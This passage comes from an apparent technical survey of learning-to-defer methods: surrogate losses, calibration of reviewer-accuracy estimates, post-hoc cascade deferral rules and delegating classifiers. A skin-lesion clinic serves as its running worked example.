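Their solution, known as one-vs-all, divides the task into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class ("is this melanoma?") and one for the reviewer ("will she be right?"). The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) turns each raw score g into a probability that always lies between 0 and 1. Training drives each class output towards P(k) and the "defer" output directly towards p, so choosing the highest output is again Bayes-optimal. The calibration gap fell to 3.01 points. One drawback is that the class probabilities no longer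 have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

One experiment compared the softmax and one-vs-all losses on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions. The simulated reviewer was a neural network that also received details such as the patient's age, and it was right on 74% of cases. The one-vs-all estimates of the reviewer's error risk were much closer to the true risks. The distance between the estimated and true distributions was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for softmax. With one-vs-all, the system was about as accurate as with the other methods on skin lesions, and more accurate on hate speech and on galaxy images.

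Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) argue in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax does not cause the impossible estimates. They prove that these estimates arise with any extra-class loss that treats all its outputs alike, including a standard one-vs-all loss. The outputs estimate different kinds of quantities, since class probabilities must add up to 1, while the reviewer's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. Capping the estimates at 1 doesn't help much, because a reviewer who is right 75% of the time would still appear to be perfect.

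Their asymmetric softmax calculates the class probabilities from the class scores alone. For the reviewer, it uses:

p = e^(defer score) / (e^(defer score) + the sum of e^(class score) over all classes except the highest-scoring one)

The probability of the highest-scoring class has the same form, with its own score in place of the "defer" score, so whichever of the two scores is higher gives the higher probability. Suppose the exponentiated scores for the three diagnoses are 6.2, 3.0 and 0.8, which gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. If the exponentiated score for "defer" is 21.5, then p = 21.5 / (21.5 + 3.0 + 0.8) = 0.85. Cao and colleagues train the class outputs on the correct labels and the "defer" output on whether the reviewer was right, and they prove that the combined loss is consistent.

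Better estimates also reduced the reviewer's workload. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, a simulated reviewer was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40.

| Loss | System error | Coverage | System error if at most 10% of cases can be deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 18.7% | 40% | 59.4% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 70% | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 85% | 22.9% |

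All three systems made about the same number of errors when they could defer freely, but the original system sent the reviewer 60% of the images and the asymmetric system only 15%. The last column shows what would happen if the reviewer had little time. The original system's error rate tripled, evidently because its classifier had learned little about many of the images it usually passed on.

A classifier specialised around a reviewer always risks doing worse when that reviewer is absent. In the two-group clinic, the specialised classifier would get 644 photographs right on a day when the dermatologist was ill, 61 fewer than the ordinary one. Cao and colleagues show that a low value of their loss guarantees a low error rate for the classifier alone as well as for the system. A clinic that can't count on its reviewer every day may prefer that guarantee to the highest possible system accuracy.

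### When the model can't represent the best rule

Consistency assumes unlimited training data and a free choice among all possible functions. A clinic that uses a linear model therefore gets no guarantee from it, even if some linear classifier and linear deferral rule would together make no errors. *Who Should Predict?* tests this case on artificial data where such a pair exists. Training with the original extra-class loss gave a system accuracy of 89.1%, and the one-vs-all loss gave 91.8%.

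The extra-class loss lacks a property called realisable consistency. A surrogate loss has this property if minimising it finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, whenever the available models include such a pair. The extra-class loss fails because it penalises the network for not learning a case even when the reviewer gets that case right. If the network put all its output on "defer", the output for the correct class would be 0 and the first term of the loss would be infinite. The loss on such a case is lowest, at 1.39, when the network puts half its output on the correct class and half on "defer". A linear model therefore keeps shifting its boundary to fit cases it could have left to the reviewer.

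*Who Should Predict?* puts both outputs inside one logarithm:

loss = −2 log(output for the correct class + [reviewer right] × output for "defer")

The network can always reach a loss of zero by naming the correct class. It can also do so by deferring, or by any mixture of the two, but only when the reviewer is right. This loss is realisable-consistent, and it reached 97.9% on the artificial data. The loss of Madras and colleagues is also realisable-consistent and reached 99.2% there, but on a CIFAR-10 task it reached only 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for the new loss. Realisable consistency therefore doesn't ensure that ordinary training will find the minimum.

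Adding a reviewer can also make training much harder computationally. If a straight line separates two classes perfectly, linear programming can find one in a reasonable time. But *Who Should Predict?* proves that when a linear classifier is trained with a linear deferral rule, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair that does noticeably better than coin-tossing, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. It considers a reviewer who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the classifier answers "yes" and the deferral rule keeps the case, so learning the pair amounts to learning a region bounded by two lines, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

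This result applies to the worst case. Moderately sized problems are often solvable, so *Who Should Predict?* also gives an exact method, which counts errors instead of using a surrogate. Each training case has one yes-or-no variable for whether the system defers and another for whether the classifier is wrong. A commercial solver then looks for the two lines that give the fewest system errors. The clinic can add conditions, such as a maximum deferral rate or equal error rates for two groups of patients. On 1,000 artificial cases where the best achievable error rate was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the original extra-class loss 21.4%.

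The advantage is much less clear on real data. *Who Should Predict?* compares seven methods on nine tasks involving photographs, chest X-rays, hate speech and criminal records. The new surrogate was the most accurate on three, and plain rejection, which uses a threshold on the classifier's confidence and no model of the reviewer, was the most accurate on four. Three of those four were versions of one photograph task with different amounts of added noise, and many of the gaps in accuracy were below one percentage point. These results suggest that real reviewers' weaknesses often follow the classifier's confidence closely enough for a threshold to work, or that there was too little data to learn anything more precise. The paper recommends trying the simple comparison of confidences first, using the exact method for small datasets and linear models, and using the new surrogate more broadly.

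*Who Should Predict?* left open whether its surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, as long as the only cost of deferring is the reviewer's errors. They derived a whole family of losses by rewriting the system loss. If c is the cost of deferring a case, the system loss on that case equals:

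c × (1 if the highest output is not the correct class) + (1 − c) × (1 if it is neither the correct class nor "defer")

Each part of this expression can be replaced with a smooth function. One such replacement uses 1 minus the relevant output and has both kinds of consistency, even when c includes a consultation fee or varies from case to case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove bounds that apply before training reaches the minimum. For the logarithmic version with a rich enough model, a surrogate loss within 0.02 of its minimum keeps the system's error rate within √(2 × 0.02) = 0.20 of the best possible rate. This guarantee is loose for a clinic whose classifier errs on 10% of cases, because the allowed gap is twice that error rate.

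In their experiments, the new losses changed the amount of deferral more than the accuracy. On photographs with human labels, training with one of them gave a system accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 96.3% for the original extra-class loss, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. But the classifier kept 77% of the photographs rather than 64%, and deferred the rest. On hate speech, the same loss led it to keep 58% of posts rather than 45%, at about the same accuracy, though the one-vs-all loss did equally well there.

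Later theory has moved towards two-stage training, which suits an organisation that already has a classifier and doesn't want to retrain it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) proves guarantees for a deferral function fitted after the classifier, and extends deferral to predicting numbers instead of classes. Its two-stage losses are also realisable-consistent when the cost of deferring is constant. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note that this property does not hold when the cost is the reviewer's errors. The two-group example shows why this is hard to avoid, since no deferral rule can correct a trained classifier's misplaced boundary. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also leaves the trained models unchanged.

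### Training with few records of the reviewer's decisions

All these methods need the reviewer's decision on each training case as well as the correct label, and the label should come from someone else. For chest X-rays, *Who Should Predict?* suggests taking the label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the decision from a radiologist outside that group, so each image needs at least four readings. Even a large set of records may contain little information about the reviewer's weaknesses. If she errs on 5% of cases, 1,000 records include only about 50 errors.

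A clinic can take a network already trained on many other images, keep most of it fixed, and fit only a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule on top. This leaves far fewer weights to estimate from the records, which may make the exact method practical.

Mozannar and Sontag instead tried using a model to fill in the missing decisions. The model has to predict only whether the reviewer was right, because their losses don't depend on which wrong answer she gave. They used CIFAR10H, which contains about fifty people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image, and this annotator was right 95.22% of the time. They assumed that the annotator's decisions were available for 5,000 images, and that another 50,000 had correct labels but no annotator decisions.

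The first method trained a model on the 5,000 images to predict the annotator's errors, used its predictions in place of the missing decisions on the 50,000, and then trained the joint system on all the data. The second trained on the 50,000 images, then used the 5,000 to learn when to defer. The third compared the confidence of a classifier trained on the 50,000 images with that of a model of the annotator trained on the 5,000.

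| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Reviews per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in decisions | 96.29% | 51.67% | 483 |
| Two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 392 |
| Comparing confidences | 95.09% | 79.48% | 205 |

Filling in decisions gave the highest accuracy but needed by far the most human work. For every 1,000 images, it got 12 more right than comparing confidences did and needed 278 more reviews, or about 23 for each additional right answer. Because the methods' coverages differ so much, their accuracies don't show which is better at choosing cases to defer. The two-step alternative was almost as accurate as filling in decisions and needed 91 fewer reviews, so a clinic with little reviewing time would have good reason to prefer it.

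The experiment was also a fairly easy test of learning from few records, because the annotator's accuracy varied only modestly between classes (91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses, for example) and 5,000 records is far more than many clinics have for one doctor. If the error predictor had been wrong about the annotator's weaknesses, the filled-in decisions would have contained the same error across 50,000 images.

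## When is the first model's own confidence enough?

Joint training isn't possible if a clinic buys its classifier ready-made. Suppose it has two fixed models, one that reads every photograph and a larger one that costs more to run. The clinic can still choose the rule for when to call the larger model. A threshold on the first model's confidence uses no information about how good the larger one is. But Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that it often performs as well as more complex methods. They set out to explain why, and to find where it fails.

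### The best rule for two fixed models

Let a be the first model's chance of being right on cases like this one, and b the second model's chance. Let c be the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors. Keeping the case costs 1 − a in expected errors, and calling the second model costs 1 − b + c. As with Chow's rule, the system should take the cheaper option on every case, so the Bayes-optimal rule is:

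call the second model when b − a > c

With c = 0.05, the clinic would make 20 calls to the second model to avoid one error. If the first model has a 62% chance of being right on a photograph and the second has an 85% chance, the gap is 0.23, which is more than 0.05, so the call is worthwhile. If the chances are 97% and 99%, the gap is only 0.02, so the call isn't worthwhile even though the second model is still better.

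Mozannar and Sontag's rule for joint training uses the highest class probability instead of *a*. A fixed model may not predict the most probable class, so *a* is the actual probability that its prediction is right.

A wrong decision about whether to defer a case adds error equal to the difference between the gap and c. If c is 0.05, keeping a case with a gap of 0.06 adds only 0.01 of an error, but keeping one with a gap of 0.45 adds 0.40. A rule can therefore make mistakes near the threshold without adding much error, as long as it defers the cases with large gaps.

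A clinic that can call the second model only a fixed number of times doesn't need to know c. It can rank its cases by b − a and call the second model on the highest-ranked ones, stopping early if b − a reaches zero. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every limit on the deferral rate corresponds to some value of c.

### Deferral curves

A deferral curve plots the system's error rate against its deferral rate. It starts at the first model's error rate, where the system defers nothing, and ends at the second model's, where it defers everything. Deferring cases at random gives a straight line between these two points. A good rule gives a curve below that line, and sometimes the system's error rate falls below that of either model alone.

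In this invented example, the second model is a specialist in pigmented lesions.

| Lesions | Photographs | First model right | Specialist right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 100 | 55% | 95% | +0.40 |
| Unpigmented | 100 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 |

If the first model is well calibrated, its confidence is 0.55 on the pigmented lesions and 0.50 on the unpigmented ones. A confidence rule defers the unpigmented lesions first, because 0.50 is lower. The optimal rule defers the pigmented lesions and keeps the unpigmented ones.

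| Deferral rate | Error rate, lowest confidence first | Error rate, random choice | Error rate, largest gap first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

At a deferral rate of 50%, the confidence rule makes more than twice as many errors as the optimal rule, and more than a random choice would. The first model's confidence is perfectly calibrated here, so better calibration wouldn't help.

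Beating random deferral doesn't show that deferring is worthwhile. In Bailo's experiments, deferring doomGemma's least confident decisions beat random deferral but never raised accuracy. Deferring to a weaker model can still help, as in the example of groups B and C. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) put the strongest of several judges first and had it pass its least confident items to weaker ones. For three types of hallucination (false or unsupported statements by a language model), balanced accuracy peaked when the strongest judge passed on 20–30% of items. For another type, every deferral rate tested lowered it. The accuracy at these peaks is probably overestimated, because the paper chose the best rates on the same items it used to measure accuracy.

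Some papers reduce the curve to a single number. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) uses a normalised area between the actual curve and an ideal one. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, also proposes a measure across all coverages and examines its best possible value. A single number makes methods easier to compare, but a clinic that can defer only 10% of its photographs needs to look at the part of the curve for that deferral rate.

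### When confidence ranks cases correctly

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a lemma about when the confidence rule has the same deferral curve as the optimal rule. It does if, for any two cases x and x′:

a(x) ≤ a(x′) exactly when a(x) − b(x) ≤ a(x′) − b(x′)

The first model's confidence is enough when the cases where it is least likely to be right are also the cases where it trails the second model by most. At a deferral rate of 20%, the confidence rule defers the fifth of cases with the lowest a, and the optimal rule defers the fifth with the lowest a − b. If a and a − b rank the cases in the same order, both rules defer the same cases and give the system the same accuracy. The same argument works at every other rate.

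The condition holds when the second model has the same chance of being right on every case, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the cases. Even a second model that is right on 80% of every kind of photograph meets the condition, although the clinic should stop deferring once a rises above 0.80 − c.

The second model's accuracy can also vary, as long as its lead over the first model shrinks when the first model's accuracy rises. Suppose the first model classifies 50%, 70% and 90% of the photographs correctly in three groups, and the second classifies 80%, 85% and 92% correctly. The gaps are 30, 15 and 2 percentage points. Both models are less accurate on the same groups, but the first model's confidence still ranks the groups correctly for deferral.

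The lemma concerns the first model's true chance of being right, so the model's reported confidence must rank cases in the same order as that chance. The confidence needn't be calibrated if the clinic sets the threshold to defer a fixed share of cases, because inflated confidences lead to the same deferrals as long as the order is unchanged. Bailo found that, among models with no training on the game, confidence was uninformative for the two most accurate, so deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random.

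*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly examines whether confidence is a sufficient statistic for the decision, meaning that once it is known, no other information, such as the input text or the full set of class scores, would change the decision. For the lesions, knowing whether the first model had answered with a pigmented type would change it.

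### Three ways the ranking fails

The first model's confidence is most clearly not enough when the second model is a specialist, because the specialist's accuracy varies between kinds of cases for reasons unrelated to that confidence. The example of the unpigmented lesions shows how a rule based only on confidence can then do harm.

The confidence rule wastes calls when labels are noisy. Suppose that for some kinds of lesion, the recorded diagnosis is effectively random. Neither model can predict it better than chance, so b − a is about zero. The first model's confidence is low on these cases, so the rule defers them first. If they make up a quarter of all photographs and the clinic can defer only a quarter, every deferred case may be one where the second model is no better. Accuracy doesn't fall, but the clinic pays for calls that don't improve it.

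The third failure comes from a shift between training and use. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider models trained on many images of some classes and few of others, then used where all classes are equally common. The first model's probabilities reflect the training mix, so its confidence is no longer a reliable guide to its accuracy. The shift may also affect the two models differently. If the larger one is much better on rare classes, two photographs on which the first model is equally confident can have very different gaps.

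### Predicting the gap without calling the second model

The optimal rule requires b before the second model has run on the case. Running that model to find b would save nothing, because the clinic would already have paid for the call. A post-hoc rule instead predicts the gap from the first model's outputs and leaves both models unchanged.

To train such a rule, the clinic runs both models on held-out photographs with known diagnoses. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three things the rule could learn to predict. Suppose one photograph shows a melanoma. The first model gives "benign" 0.62 and "melanoma" 0.30, while the second gives "melanoma" 0.75.

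| Estimator | What it learns to predict | Value for this photograph | When it calls the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | Whether the second model is right (1 or 0) minus whether the first is | 1 − 0 = 1 | Prediction above c |
| Diff-Prob | The second model's probability for the correct class minus the first's | 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 | Prediction above c |
| MaxProb | The second model's confidence | 0.75 | Prediction minus the first model's confidence above c |

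The Diff-01 value, averaged over many similar photographs, equals b − a, the quantity used in the optimal rule. But each photograph contributes only −1, 0 or 1, so the average is noisy when there are few of them. Diff-Prob uses finer values, but their accuracy depends on the two models' probabilities. MaxProb doesn't require the correct diagnosis, so its training data is easier to obtain. But it relies on the second model's confidence, which can be badly wrong outside that model's specialism. In one experiment, a model trained only on dog breeds could be highly confident about images that contained no dog.

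The rule is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs are the first model's ten highest probabilities, their overall spread (measured by entropy) and the class the first model chose, but not the image. It can learn to call a dog specialist when the first model answers with a dog breed, which a confidence threshold can't do. But it can't learn about a weakness in the second model that is unrelated to the first model's outputs.

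Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the average total loss, counting errors and calls, exceeds the minimum by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the predicted gap. If that error is 0.05, the excess is at most 0.10. The bound is loose, since most mistakes near the threshold add far less.

They also identify two situations in which a post-hoc rule adds little. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, the best prediction of its confidence is a constant, and MaxProb becomes the confidence rule again. If the second model's probabilities are exactly the true ones, predicting its confidence means estimating the highest true class probability. The first model was already trained to estimate that, so a small network that reads only the first model's outputs is unlikely to do better.

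### Where post-hoc rules helped and where they didn't

In their specialist experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 119 of them dogs. They trained the first model, MobileNet V2, on all the classes, and the second, the larger EfficientNet B0, on all the dog images and a varying share of the others. When the second model was a generalist, trained on all the other images too, deferring based on the first model's confidence alone was highly competitive. When the second model was trained on only 4% or 2% of the other images, the post-hoc rules were more accurate, especially at low deferral rates.

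In the label-noise experiments, the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes had random labels. The post-hoc rules beat plain confidence over a wide range of deferral rates because they learned not to defer cases where the first model's confidence was extremely low. Diff-01 also did significantly better than plain confidence on a version of the Mini-ImageNet image dataset with 60% noisy labels.

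To create a shift, they trained both models on 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The post-hoc rules, especially Diff-01, had clearer gains with 25 common classes than with 50. The larger model was better at rare classes overall, and Diff-01 learned to send it images from those classes.

Plain confidence did about as well in several settings:

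- On CIFAR-100 with equal numbers of training images in every class, the post-hoc rules gained little or nothing.
- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a tiny first model deferred to a highly accurate second one. This is close to the constant-error case in the lemma.
- With 8% of the non-dog images, the second model was less specialised and its advantage was harder to predict. Diff-01 fitted its training cases well but failed on new ones, even though its network was small.

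*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* made a similar comparison that included its own method. On clean CIFAR-100 data, Diff-01, MaxProb and both versions of the new method stayed within about 0.4 percentage points of plain confidence at all seven reported deferral rates. A clinic with a generalist second model and reliable labels therefore has little reason to train anything more complex than a confidence threshold.

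The gains under shift warrant some caution because the deferral rule in the density-ratio experiments was trained on clean data, even when the two classifiers had been trained on noisy or unbalanced data. The rule could learn how the classifiers behaved under the test conditions. A clinic whose patients change after it has fitted the rule doesn't have that advantage. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* describes the reliability of confidence-based deferral under shift as largely unexplored. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) lists both Chow's rule and an earlier post-hoc method as having no fallback for inputs outside the range of the training data.

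### Why a consultation fee can spoil joint training

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) proposed that earlier method in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They found that joint training can go wrong when each call to the second model carries a fixed penalty in addition to the penalty for that model's errors. A fixed penalty is unavoidable when the second model is a larger network, because every call uses more computation.

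The extra-class loss gives the correct class a weight of 1, and gives "defer" a weight of 1 if the reviewer is right. The general form of the loss accounts for a fee c for deferring by adding c to the weight of every class except "defer", including the wrong ones. This does little harm with three diagnoses. If c = 0.10, the correct class is certain and the reviewer is wrong, the ideal outputs are 1.10 / 1.30 = 0.85 for the correct class and 0.10 / 1.30 = 0.08 for each of the other two.

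With 100 classes, the added weights total 10, far more than the original 1. The ideal output for the correct class is now 1.10 / 11 = 0.10, and for each wrong class it is 0.10 / 11 = 0.009. The correct class still has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent. But the margin is so small that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the correct class with another. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its training images as the fee rose.

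Mozannar and Sontag's original version adds these extra weights only on cases the reviewer gets wrong, so it underfits less. The one-vs-all loss also underfits once it includes a fee, but neither loss does without one.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies. Both start with joint training at a fee of zero.

Threshold correction adds the fee when the system makes its decision. It subtracts c from the reviewer's estimated chance of being right, then compares the result with the highest class probability. For a network trained with the extra-class loss, the supplementary material for *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* gives an equivalent rule in terms of the "defer" output q:

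defer when (1 + c) × q − c > the highest class output

In the earlier example with p = 0.85, the outputs were 0.46 for "defer" and 0.34 for "benign". With a fee of 0.05, the left side is 0.43, which is above 0.34, so the photograph goes to the dermatologist. With a fee of 0.25, the left side falls to 0.32 and the classifier keeps the case. Training with the extra-class loss often gives poor estimates of p, so Narasimhan and colleagues prefer a combined loss, with softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for the reviewer.

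The other remedy, rejector training, freezes the class scores and retrains only the "defer" score with the fee included. This keeps the fee from damaging the classifier, but the "defer" score must be retrained for each new fee.

They tested both post-hoc methods with second models trained only on 5 of CIFAR-10's classes, 50 of CIFAR-100's or ImageNet's dogs. Both methods were more accurate than joint training with a penalty for deferring at most deferral rates, particularly when the system deferred few cases. When the penalty was high, the jointly trained systems did significantly worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Chow's rule did poorly at high deferral rates because it sent the specialists images from classes they hadn't trained on. When the second model had trained on every class, Chow's rule was competitive again, and the post-hoc methods were at best slightly better.

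### Changing the deferral rate without retraining

A clinic's reviewing capacity may change from week to week. The clinic can adjust a confidence threshold to match without retraining, and it can do the same with any post-hoc rule that gives each case a score. Ponomarev uses this approach for human reviewers, ranking cases by the expected benefit of delegating them. In experiments on CIFAR10H, the method performed better than existing ones.

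*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* builds its score differently, by giving each training case one weight for the first model and another for the second. Each weight is e^(−loss/γ), where γ is a setting called the temperature. With a loss of 1 for an error and γ = 0.5, a model's weight is 1 on a case it gets right and 0.135 on a case it gets wrong. A small network learns to tell the two sets of weighted cases apart, and its score can be converted into the ratio of the weights for any new case.

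For the pigmented lesions, the average weight is 0.61 for the first model and 0.96 for the specialist, a ratio of 0.64. For the unpigmented lesions, the averages are 0.57 and 0.39, a ratio of 1.44. The rule defers the cases with the lowest ratios first, so it correctly starts with the pigmented lesions.

However, a ratio doesn't always rank cases in the same order as a difference. If the first model is right on 10% of one group and the second model on 20%, the ratio is 0.72. If they are right on 60% and 80% of another group, it is 0.79. Ranking by the ratio would defer the first group first, although deferring the second would prevent twice as many errors per call. The paper's exact guarantee therefore applies to one cost at a time and generally requires different temperatures for the two models.

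Its experiments moved the threshold anyway, with equal temperatures. The new method was usually the best or second best across noisy, unbalanced and specialist versions of CIFAR-100 and medical image datasets. Plain confidence did extremely badly on a skin-lesion dataset with a specialist second model. Diff-01 beat the new method there and on unbalanced CIFAR-100, but failed on tissue images with a specialist. Since a simpler estimator sometimes does better, the main argument for density ratios is that they fail less often.

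### Post-hoc rules compared with joint training

The two approaches need similar kinds of data but different amounts. Joint training needs the reviewer's answer on every training case. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted their post-hoc rules on 5,000 held-out cases for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet. If the second model is a computer program, its answers are easy to collect because the clinic can run it on any labelled photograph. A human reviewer may take years to make 5,000 decisions, and Diff-01's target is nonzero only for cases where one party is right and the other is wrong.

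Training a post-hoc rule took far less computing than training the models themselves. The two ImageNet models took about seven and four hours to train, each on eight of Google's specialised processors, while a post-hoc rule took a few minutes on one graphics card. Joint training may not be an option for models that need far more computing than these, or that a clinic can reach only through a supplier.

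Accuracy depends on how much specialising would improve the first model. In the earlier two-group clinic, even a perfect post-hoc rule couldn't recover most of the specialised classifier's gain. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first model needs to be good, since its errors carry over into the final system. Both of their remedies begin with joint training, so their results show that the fee is better added afterwards, not that joint training is unnecessary.

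With two large networks that already exist, it is sensible to try the confidence threshold first and compare both models' accuracy on held-out cases, grouped by the first model's confidence and predicted class. If the second model's lead shrinks steadily as the first model's confidence rises, and is similar across classes at the same confidence, a post-hoc rule can add little. If the lead differs sharply between classes, Diff-01 or a density-ratio score may be worth the few minutes it takes to train, provided the clinic tests it on cases not used for training.

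## How are several deferral rules chained?

In a cascade, or chain of models, the first model answers a case or defers it to the next, the second does the same with the cases it receives, and the last stage has to answer. Autio (2008), in *Modeling Efficient Classification as a Process of Confidence Assessment and Delegation*, says that stages in such a system should be ordered from least to most computing, and that every stage must be able to end the process by answering.

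### Ten thousand photographs and three stages

In this example with invented numbers, the clinic receives 10,000 photographs. A small model reads all of them, a larger model reads those the small one passes on, and a dermatologist decides the rest. Each photograph costs 1 unit for the small model to read, 10 for the larger model and 500 for the dermatologist.

| Stage | Received | Kept | Right | Total cost |
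|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10,000 | 7,000 | 6,930 (99%) | 10,000 |
| Larger model | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 30,000 |
| Dermatologist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 500,000 |
| Whole chain | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,680 (96.8%) | 540,000 |

Sending every photograph to the dermatologist would cost 5,000,000 units, more than nine times as much as the chain. The 85% is her accuracy on the photographs that both models found hard. She would match the chain's accuracy by herself if she were right on 98.1% of the other 9,000.

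Consultations account for 93% of the chain's cost, so a stage is valuable mainly for the consultations it prevents. Without the larger model, the dermatologist would receive 3,000 photographs and the total cost would rise to 1,510,000. A reading by the larger model costs a fiftieth as much as a consultation, so the model saves money if it decides more than 2% of the photographs it receives without deferring them.

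The case for the small model is weaker. If the larger model read every photograph and kept the same 9,000, the total would be 600,000 units, so the small model saves 60,000. Suppose the larger model would make 35 errors on the 7,000 photographs where the small one makes 70. The small model then saves about 1,700 units per extra error, and a clinic that values avoiding a wrong diagnosis at more than that should drop the small model.

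### Delegating classifiers

The example takes its models as given. Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo (2004), in *Delegating Classifiers*, build the models and the chain together. Giraud-Carrier (2022), in *Combining Base-Learners into Ensembles*, sets out the procedure:

1. Train a model on all the training cases.
2. Set a confidence threshold for it.
3. Set aside the training cases whose confidence is above the threshold. The model keeps these.
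4. Train the next model only on the remaining cases.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no cases remain or the chain has reached its maximum length.

The user chooses a share ρ, and the algorithm finds the highest threshold at which the model is confident about at least that share.

A global threshold applies to all classes together, while a stratified one is set separately for each class. An absolute threshold is measured as a share of all the training cases, and a relative one as a share of the cases the previous model passed on, so there are four possible settings. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 training photographs, 900 benign and 100 melanomas, and sets ρ at 0.5. If the first model passes on 500, the requirement for the second model depends on the setting.

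| Setting | The second model must be confident about |
|---|---|
| Global absolute | 500 of all 1,000 photographs |
| Global relative | 250 of the 500 it received |
| Stratified absolute | 450 of all 900 benign moles and 50 of all 100 melanomas |
| Stratified relative | 225 of the 450 benign moles and 25 of the 50 melanomas it received |

With a relative threshold, the training set halves at every stage, but with an absolute threshold, how much it shrinks is uncertain. For example, the second model might be confident about 500 photographs, but if the first model had already kept 400 of them, the second would keep only 100 new ones.

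Stratifying matters because classifiers tend to be more confident about common classes. A global threshold might keep 495 benign moles and only 5 melanomas. The second model would then learn from a set with 19% melanomas, nearly twice the share in the full set. With stratified thresholds, the share stays at 10%.

A new case can go through the finished chain in two ways. In iterative delegation, it moves from model to model until one model's confidence meets its threshold or the case reaches the last model, whose answer is used regardless. Round-rebound works only with two models. If the second model's confidence is also below its threshold, the case returns to the first, whose answer is final. Suppose the first model calls a mole benign with confidence 0.62 and has a threshold of 0.80, while the second calls it a melanoma with confidence 0.55 and has a threshold of 0.70. Iterative delegation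 outputs "melanoma", and round-rebound outputs "benign". Returning the case makes some sense because the first model was trained on the full range of photographs and the second only on the difficult ones, but the final answer comes from a model whose confidence was below its own threshold.

Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo compared delegation with two established ways of combining models. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the same data and takes a vote of their predictions. Boosting trains models in sequence, gives more weight to the cases earlier models got wrong, and takes a weighted vote. In their experiments, delegation was "not far behind" these methods in accuracy, so it needs some other advantage to justify using it. They name three.

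Training is more efficient, since each model learns from fewer cases than the one before. With 1,000 photographs and a relative ρ of 0.5, four models learn from 1,875 photographs in total, while four bagged models with samples of 1,000 would need 4,000. The results are also easier to understand, because each answer comes from one model rather than a vote. The user can also simplify the chain by removing the parts of a model that lead only to delegation. In a decision tree, for example, if both branches below a question end in "pass it on", the user can remove the question.

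### Reweighting the cases, or only dismissing them

Under delegation, once a model keeps a training case, later models don't train on it. Cascading, which Alpaydin and Kaynak developed in papers from 1998 and 2000, leaves every case in the training set but changes its weight. As Giraud-Carrier describes the method, a case's weight for the next model is proportional to 1 minus the current model's confidence. A photograph with a confidence of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05 and one with a confidence of 0.55 gets 0.45, so the next model is nine times as likely to draw the second photograph for training.

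The models in this kind of cascade also differ in type. The early ones may be small neural networks, and the last is a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by the most similar training cases it has stored. The early models in effect learn rules that cover most cases, and the last one handles the exceptions. The cascade uses the answer from the first model whose confidence reaches that model's threshold, and the thresholds never fall from one stage to the next.

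Boosting also reweights cases, but by error instead of doubt. If the first model calls a melanoma benign with a confidence of 0.97, boosting increases the case's weight because the answer is wrong. Cascading gives it a weight of only 0.03, and delegation leaves it out of the second model's training set. Neither cascading nor delegation focuses later models on the first model's confident mistakes, and the chain will not pass those mistakes on when it is in use.

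Viola and Jones's face detector, published in 2001, restricts what a stage may answer. The detector examines an image through a very large number of small windows, few of which contain a face. Each stage either dismisses a window as "not a face" or passes it on, and a window counts as a face only if it passes every stage. Suppose there are ten stages, and each passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it:

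faces that pass all ten stages = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

non-faces that pass all ten stages = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

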